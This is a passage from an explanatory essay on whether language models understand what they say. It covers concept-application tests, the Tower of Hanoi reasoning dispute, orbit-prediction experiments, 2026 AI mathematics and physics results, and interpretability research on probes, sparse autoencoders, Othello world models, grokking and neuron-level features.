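| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to supply text for a poem in that scheme, its words did not rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of answers.

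Another test measured consistency. Models produced examples and non-examples of each concept, then classified their own output in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. Two models trained to reason before answering contradicted themselves far less often, o3-mini in about 1.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two worst models at editing, so consistency did not guarantee that a model could use the concept.

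The study makes a strong case that a model's correct definition of a concept is poor evidence that it can use the concept. The models got nearly all the definitions right, so a right definition could hardly separate the concepts a model could use from those it couldn't. Adding a few correct classifications to the keystone only modestly improved predictions of whether a model would get ten further questions right.

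It is harder to tell how many of the errors came from misunderstanding a concept. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9% of examples on game theory, where the right answer can be calculated. It misclassified about 41% on psychological biases, but those answers were judged against the majority opinion of three psychologists on questions such as whether the writer of a Reddit post showed "naive cynicism". Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements. Some generation tasks were also hard. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, which are outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of failures they thought people would avoid, but did not give the whole test to people.

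All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, but more recent work has found a similar weakness in another field. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models could detect when a term appeared in the wrong context but could not reliably judge definitions, and sometimes rejected correct ones. It attributes this to pretraining, which it says rewards learning which words occur together more than learning how their meanings relate. The errors are consistent with that explanation but also with others, since the training objective does not determine what a network learns.

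### The puzzle dispute

Puzzles let researchers increase the difficulty without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same simple procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

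*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested this puzzle and three others on models that write a chain of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer directly. On easy puzzles the direct versions did as well or better, and on harder ones the reasoning versions did better. Past a certain size, both scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well under their output limit.

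Two details seemed especially damaging. The models did no better when the prompt included the solution procedure and they only had to follow it. Claude also solved the five-disk tower almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. In that puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

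Newspapers reported the paper as a warning about the limits of AI, and a reply appeared within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. No solution exists for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the paper's scoring had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens a move, a 15-disk solution takes roughly 330,000 tokens, far more than the limits of 64,000 and 100,000 that Lawsen assumed. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models usually got it right, though the number of trials was small.

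The objection about the boat is correct, and the revised version of Apple's paper drops those puzzles, along with towers of more than 12 disks. The length limit explains less, because models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within it. Their first illegal move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came early and suggests that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, which could explain an incomplete list of moves but not an illegal move.

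A better explanation may be that small errors add up. Suppose a solver gets each move right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake. The probability of finishing is

$$0.99^{31} \approx 73\%, \qquad 0.99^{255} \approx 8\%, \qquad 0.99^{1023} \approx 0.003\%$$

for five, eight and ten disks. The score collapses although the solver follows the same rule equally well throughout. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at temperature zero, where it always writes the most probable token. This rules out bad luck in sampling, but a model whose most probable move is occasionally wrong would still fail. The explanation doesn't cover the 11-move river crossing, however, which is too short for rare slips to matter much.

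Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that answer length could not be the obstacle, but the model still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. However, the model solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take 200 moves, and had little trouble with a two-person boat. The hardest crossings for it had four or five pairs and a three-person boat, because very few sequences of moves solve them.

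Newer models can solve harder puzzles before they start to fail, but they do still fail. In *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5 scored about 72% on the hardest group of problems, while most open-weight models failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi with six or more disks. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved considerably larger puzzles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study. The two newer models also got further with the Tower of Hanoi than with puzzles that impose many constraints at once. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026.

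The two sides tested different things. To produce 255 correct moves, a model has to keep track of the disks without error, and the models Apple tested were bad at that. Writing the program requires knowing the general rule, but the program is a standard exercise in many programming courses, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when they explain why they did not allow tools. Neither result is strong evidence of whether a model could find such a rule in a puzzle nobody has described before.

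### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied whether a network can predict something accurately without capturing the law behind it. In their example, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which predicted orbits very well but did not explain them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applies to problems Kepler's description does not cover, such as the tides.

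Vafa and colleagues trained the network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. It was designed like a language model, but it was not a chatbot and was trained on no text. It had 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then gave the network some examples of the force that a sun exerts on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. According to Newton, that force is

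$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that had worked out how gravity moves planets should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best matched them, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part at all. A simple program that received the true positions, velocities and masses led them to Newton's law every time.

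In a smaller test, three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most answers were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law. This looks like another case of models failing to apply what they can explain, but the prompt called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the models first had to guess what the numbers measured.

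Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the original failure to the way the network received its data. Each coordinate had come as one of 7,000 tokens, and the network began training without any information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, its internal map of space was too blurred to give the accurate distances it needed to calculate gravity. They trained new networks on ordinary numbers instead, adding random noise so that the networks learned to cope with small errors.

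What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. A network given 100 previous positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. A network given only two did the reverse, because two positions are enough to show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all that Newton's theory requires. The network that had learned Kepler's ellipses predicted orbits better, so anyone choosing between the two by their predictions would have picked the one without Newton's law, just as LOOK-UP scored higher than EQUATION on the test.

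These experiments refute the claim that any model that predicts well has learned the underlying law. They reveal less about chatbots, because chatbots learn from textbooks that state Newton's law and work through problems with it. They also don't show that a network trained on sequences never learns how a domain works, and researchers who study the insides of networks have found maps of some simple worlds there.

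### Proofs, calculations and professional work in 2026

If language models could only recombine familiar material, they should do badly on problems that nobody has solved. Mathematics is the clearest test, because a program can check every step of a proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. The release included a version of the proof written for Lean, one such program. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

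Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long the logic problem 3-SAT must take to solve. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

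*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 research calculations in physics, each with a definite answer that had never been published. A typical one would take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem. With only 50 problems, the true success rate on such questions could plausibly be as low as about 89%, which is still very high. The researchers at first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Correcting errors is part of functional understanding, and there would be no reason for a model that only imitated the expected answer to depart from it.

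Results are less even on *PHYRD* (2026), a set of tasks based on reproducing and extending physics research. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on 22 of the 29 tasks in one group, but scored only 2 out of 6 and 2 out of 5 on its two worst tasks. DeepSeek v4 Pro got full marks on fewer tasks but scored higher on both of those.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

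An average of 82% does not indicate a lack of understanding, and most people would also fall short of a research group's standard for its own staff. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The failures were mainly in judging what to investigate and what mattered in the results. Chandra and colleagues' physics problems required little of this judgement, since each had a well-defined question and a final answer.

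### What an odd error proves

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is among those who use strange mistakes as evidence against current AI, and the argument has some force. A person who could explain a rhyme scheme would very rarely try to complete a rhyme with a word that didn't fit and then recognize that it didn't rhyme. If the same were true of models, one such failure would be strong evidence that a model had explained the scheme without understanding it.

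How strongly a failure counts against understanding depends on how often a model that did understand would make the same error. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 70% confident that a model understands rhyme schemes, and that a model without this understanding would fail the task 60% of the time. If a model with it would fail only 5% of the time, as a person might, one failure reduces the confidence to about 16%. But language models read and write tokens and have never heard a word spoken, so they may find rhyming hard even if they understand rhyme schemes. If a model that understood the scheme would still fail 30% of the time, the same failure reduces the confidence only to about 54%. Arguments that odd errors show a lack of understanding usually rely on a failure rate close to the 5%, which comes from experience with people.

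Repeated failures are stronger evidence, particularly when researchers have ruled out other explanations. In the transparent bag test, spelling out what "transparent" implies separated a gap in knowledge about bags from an inability to track beliefs. Similarly, the models Apple tested still failed when given the solution procedure, so their difficulty was at least partly in carrying out the steps, not only in finding them.

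A common reply to sceptics is that human understanding is also graded and patchy. Around 1990, the physicist Eric Mazur discovered that many of his students at Harvard could recite Newton's laws and solve textbook problems but thought a heavy truck exerts more force on a light car in a collision than the car exerts on the truck. By Newton's third law, the forces are equal. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people rated their understanding of zips and flush toilets much lower after trying to explain how they work. People, like models, can repeat what they can't use, which weakens the assumption that a person who correctly answers a few well-chosen questions must understand the subject.

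Mitchell accepts part of this reply. In an interview (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*), she agrees that individual people "aren't that general" in their intelligence and says human generality comes more from living among others. But she also thinks dealing with novelty takes something like a model of the world, or a collection of them, and in March 2026 she did not believe language models had this ability yet. The proofs that followed in the autumn make her view hard to defend for mathematics, but Epoch's results suggest it may still hold for work in which nobody has specified the problem.

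The comparison with people also leaves out how much harder it can be to predict a model's failures from its successes. Mazur's students made the same mistake about the truck for the same reason, so a teacher could predict and correct it. Gaps in understanding are less of a problem when people know where they are. If a doctor knows little about skin diseases, a hospital can send those patients to someone else, but it can't do the same for software whose gaps it hasn't found.

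### What a proof proves

A system cannot have memorized a proof that nobody had written before. Trial and error is a more plausible explanation, but blind search is unlikely to find a long proof, even if the system can make many attempts and use a proof checker to discard the bad ones. If a proof took 1,000 steps and the system had only two plausible choices at each, there would be $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, candidate proofs. A system that finds a correct one must be good at telling which steps are promising, and in mathematics that is a large part of grasping how things are connected.

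It still matters which system did the work. A model with a proof checker and thousands of attempts may succeed where the model alone would fail, and when mathematicians also choose the approach, some of the understanding is theirs. An announcement that a result was "proved with AI" doesn't specify how much the model did alone. Anthropic's report that Claude found the core algorithm without human input is better evidence about the model itself, although it doesn't show that Claude could do so in an ordinary conversation.

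A proof is also weak evidence of ability in other subjects. If a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, people would reasonably expect her to be able to check a spreadsheet and summarise her own findings, because those abilities tend to go together in people. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about definitions applies here too. The links between abilities that make human exams informative may not hold for a model, so its success at something very hard does not guarantee success at something easier. For the same reason, failing a task that any competent person would pass does not show that a model lacks the harder ability. Lin recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can perform reliably, rather than whether it thinks like a human or understands nothing. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers are strong evidence that it can do well-defined calculations in theoretical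 physics, but weak evidence that it could decide which calculation was worth doing.

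## What researchers have found inside language models

A test score may not show whether a program uses a table like LOOK-UP's or a formula like EQUATION's, but a programmer could tell at once by reading the code. Researchers can also look inside a language model and record every number it computes while it writes a reply, but there are billions of these numbers, and they are unlabelled. *Interpretability* is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Its main methods, from weakest evidence to strongest, are probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions.

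### From reading activity to changing it

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a model's internal activity. To test whether a model registers the tense of a sentence, they record its activity on thousands of sentences, label each sentence as past or present, and train the probe to predict the label from the activity. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activity contains information about tense. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such studies flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length.

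A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A sentence contains its tense, and a network can preserve that information without using it. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input. A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself, as a strong chess player can work out the best move from the position on the board. Researchers therefore compare the trained network with an untrained one and often prefer *linear* probes, which only multiply each number in the activity by a fixed weight and add up the results.

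Anyone who trains a probe must also decide beforehand what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* removes this requirement. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of patterns from a long list, using only a few patterns at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity at one layer, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for any mismatch between the two sides and for the total activity of the features. The second penalty pushes most of the $f_i(x)$ to zero. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

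If one of these patterns matches something people recognise, the match is better evidence than a successful probe, because nobody gave the autoencoder labels. But the match is still only a correlation, and Beckmann and Queloz note that any network that compresses its data efficiently will have internal quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data. The usual overall scores for autoencoders also distinguish poorly between features the network has learned and artefacts of the method.

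An *intervention* tests whether the model uses a pattern. Researchers change the pattern in the model's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts. An intervention differs from a probe as a drug trial differs from a survey which finds that healthy people take more vitamins. If the pattern were a by-product that the model didn't use, changing it would be unlikely to produce exactly the predicted effect, so a successful intervention has a much higher likelihood ratio than a successful probe.

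### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024 and has long since replaced. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the activity halfway through the model. Anthropic had previously tried the method on a single-layer network, and it was unclear whether it would work on a large one. The biggest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of its features stayed inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

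One feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, it also responded more strongly than any other feature to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text. A program that had only counted which English words occur together would have no pattern shared across languages and pictures.

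Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. The label fitted the strongest activations very well and the weaker ones less well. Some of the weaker ones were on text about other bridges or San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name gives a false sense of security, because the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the feature is active. Both can be right if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. Templeton and colleagues put more weight on the strong ones because these affect the model's behaviour most, but the label describes only the text that activates the feature most strongly.

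The researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model replied that it was an AI and had none. The altered model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," and described its orange colour and suspension cables. The researchers had named the feature based on texts about the bridge, so its effect in a conversation unrelated to bridges is good evidence that the name was right. But ten times the maximum is far outside ordinary operation, so the experiment can't show exactly what the feature does at normal strength. It also provides little evidence about how much the model knows about the bridge.

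A less famous feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is more relevant to understanding. It was active on a short Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt", and on the same typo in two other programming languages, but not in English directions to turn "rihgt". It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes unrelated to spelling. These mistakes look different on the page, but error messages tend to follow all of them, which may be how the model came to group them.

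The model produced an error message for a correct program when the researchers forced this feature to a high value. When they forced it to a large negative value on the faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake. In one variation, it rewrote the program with the spelling corrected. So the model appears to use this feature to represent whether code contains an error, a distinction a programmer would also recognise.

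### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Nobody can completely describe the world that Claude's training text is about, so it is hard to check how accurately the model represents it. Researchers therefore also study small networks trained on a world simple enough to describe completely. The classic example, from 2022, before ChatGPT, uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. This can happen in several directions at once, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some care.

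In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written as lists such as "C5" and "D6", to predict the next move. The data did not describe the board, colours or rules, or show that C4 is next to C5. After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy made illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

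They then used probes to look for the state of the board inside the network. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, only somewhat better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. More complicated probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, against about 26% on an untrained network. The trained network clearly contained the state of the board, but seemingly in a form that was hard to read.

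In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network represented the board in a simple form. Earlier probes had been trained to detect black and white discs, but the network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This is convenient because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. A linear probe trained to label squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was correct on up to 99.6% of them, compared with about 75% for one trained to label them as "black", "white" or "empty". A linear probe is too simple to work out an Othello position for itself, so the network must have done so. The result also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, since the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong terms.

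Both teams tested whether the network used this representation. They altered the network's activity to change the probe's reading of one square, then compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

| Change to the represented board | Average errors if the predictions had stayed the same | Average errors after the change |
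|---|---|---|
| One disc recoloured, possible position (2022) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc recoloured, impossible position (2022) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc recoloured by adding a single pattern (2023) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc removed by adding a single pattern (2023) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The network's predictions followed the rules of the game even in impossible positions, which no sequence of legal moves can reach. This is the most convincing result, because the network could not have memorized moves for these positions in training.

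*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven models, including newer ones such as LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board's layout from lists of moves and developed very similar features for it. These results refute the claim that a network trained to predict tokens can learn only which tokens tend to occur together. But Othello has a few exact rules, and the network was trained on 20 million games that contained no mistakes. People who write about the tides leave things out and get things wrong, so a chatbot's representation of the tides could be much less accurate or missing altogether.

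### Addition on a circle

The board represents one situation at a time. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small network had learned a general method for *modular addition*, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network's modulus was 113, which gives 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible addition problems. The researchers trained it on only some of these, so it could not get the others right by looking up stored answers.

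The network's method treats numbers as positions on a circle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as representing each number as a rotation and then combining the rotations. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a modulus $p$, it has three steps:

1. The network turns the inputs into waves, $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$, for a few frequencies $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $k$ is a whole number.
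2. It combines the waves using the standard rules of trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is a sum of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies, and the answer with the highest score wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of full turns. This happens at every frequency when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of $p$. The method therefore produces the remainder without dividing.

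A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 9 and leaves a remainder of 2. With $k = 1$, the angle for one step is a seventh of a turn, and the first formula gives

$$\cos(5w)\cos(4w) - \sin(5w)\sin(4w) \approx (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22.$$

This is the cosine of both $9w$ and $2w$, because 9 and 2 are at the same point on a circle with seven positions. The table gives the scores of all seven answers for two frequencies.

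| Answer | Score with $k = 1$ | Score with $k = 2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding the second increases its lead over the closest wrong answers from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. With 113 positions and $k = 1$, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a tiny error could change the result. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the original networks used between three and eight frequencies. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by examining the weights and activity,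 and by removing particular frequencies to see how the answers changed.

### From memorising to generalising

Networks trained on such problems often *grok*. For a long time they answer the training examples perfectly but fail on new ones, and then within a short period they get the new ones right as well. From the outside, this looks like sudden insight. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

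Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was gradual, and they divided training into three phases. The network first memorises the training examples. Next it builds the *circuit* for the rotation method. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, the network loses the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that memorisation acts as noise on new examples, so the general method has little effect on the score until cleanup is under way. The score jumps during cleanup, although the circuit formed earlier.

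Cleanup happens because training usually penalises large weights as well as wrong answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. A memorising circuit needs more capacity for every extra example, while the rotation method handles all 12,769 sums with the same few waves. The general circuit takes longer to form, but once it exists, the network can use it to meet its training objective with smaller weights. So for part of training, a test of new sums would have suggested that the network had only memorised, even though it had already built much of the general method.

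Whether researchers find a clean result depends on how the network was trained and how they analyze it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that networks trained with different settings can learn qualitatively different mechanisms. For modular multiplication, earlier analyses had found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to an analysis suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 can be written as a power of 3. Dividing $3^5$ by 7 leaves 5, and dividing $3^4$ by 7 leaves 4. To multiply 5 by 4, one can add the exponents to get $3^9$, which leaves 6, just as 20 does. When the analysis used exponents like these, the network's activity was simple, and the network was converting multiplication into addition.

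### Partial rules and several mechanisms at once

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the Othello network uses more than one circuit for the same task. If the network always works out the board first, the state of the board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. They found that from about the thirtieth move, the order was often reversed. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these endgames, with only about 0.11 errors on average.

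Other researchers later studied how such a network works out the board and found a large collection of rules that each cover a small area and are usually but not always right. For example, if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule makes the network treat B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to hold the opponent's discs. This is sometimes wrong, and rules in later layers correct it. Some neurons mostly track the move number, which helps because corner squares are never legal at the very start. The researchers could not rule out a more concise underlying procedure, but their best guess was that there wasn't one.

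A collection of partial rules may be a reasonable way to represent a board. A person would replay the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers and has to do much of the work in parallel. Many local checks that correct one another may be close to the best it can do. However, these checks can fail in some unusual positions and lead the network to predict an illegal move, which a short conventional program would never do.

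Ordinary arithmetic in language models is similar. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several open models did sums using many neurons, each of which responded to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. Together the neurons usually picked out the right answer, though none computed the sum alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-part method for adding 36 and 59 resembles this. These models neither store every sum nor follow one procedure that works for all numbers, so they can do very well on common sums and fail on longer ones.

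Beckmann and Queloz argue that cruder mechanisms, such as reciting memorised text or tracking statistics on short word sequences, persist alongside features and general circuits in the same model. If so, nobody can settle in general whether language models rely on deep or shallow regularities, because the answer may differ between two questions in one conversation. A chatbot might rely mostly on remembered phrasing to explain why there are two high tides a day, but use something more general to say what would happen if the Moon's orbit changed. This would also help explain why models that define a concept perfectly sometimes fail to apply it.

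### How readable single neurons are

A neuron is one of the small units that a network is built from, and it produces a single number for each token. For years, most researchers thought it was hopeless to try to read a model through its neurons, even though they were the obvious place to start. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and mixing unrelated concepts together. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely to undo this mixing. Anthropic (2025) still based its explanations of large models on features.

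Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations based on neurons can be as simple as those based on autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. For questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step, such as Texas in this example. They could change the model's answer by altering these neurons.

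In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, by its most generous measure.

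On this account, much of what looks like arbitrary mixing comes from neurons extending their original jobs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final state might think the neuron combined unrelated things. Cammarata calls the percentages preliminary and says they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other landmarks.

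A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a selection of specialised parts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts raised the model's prediction penalty by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

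In November, Anthropic published related results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

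Their readings rely partly on the J-lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy data corrupts some of the J-lens's readings and describe a version that reduces the problem. The evidence from interventions is more reassuring. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that changing selected neurons steered models about as well as methods that need extra training. The same approach was usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

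Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests of whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it responds to related inputs and whether it plays one causal role. The "John" neuron fails the first test and arguably passes the second. It also shows that a neuron can be easy to interpret without doing anything sophisticated. Making "John" more likely is a simple operation, and finding the neuron that does it teaches a researcher something about the model but gives little evidence that the model understands the Gospels.

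Researchers also disagree about scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its prediction penalty from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's test. Across 23 open models, the larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. So even if nearly every neuron has a short and accurate description, explaining how a large model produced one token may require combining a very large number of those descriptions.

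## What interpretability could and could not establish

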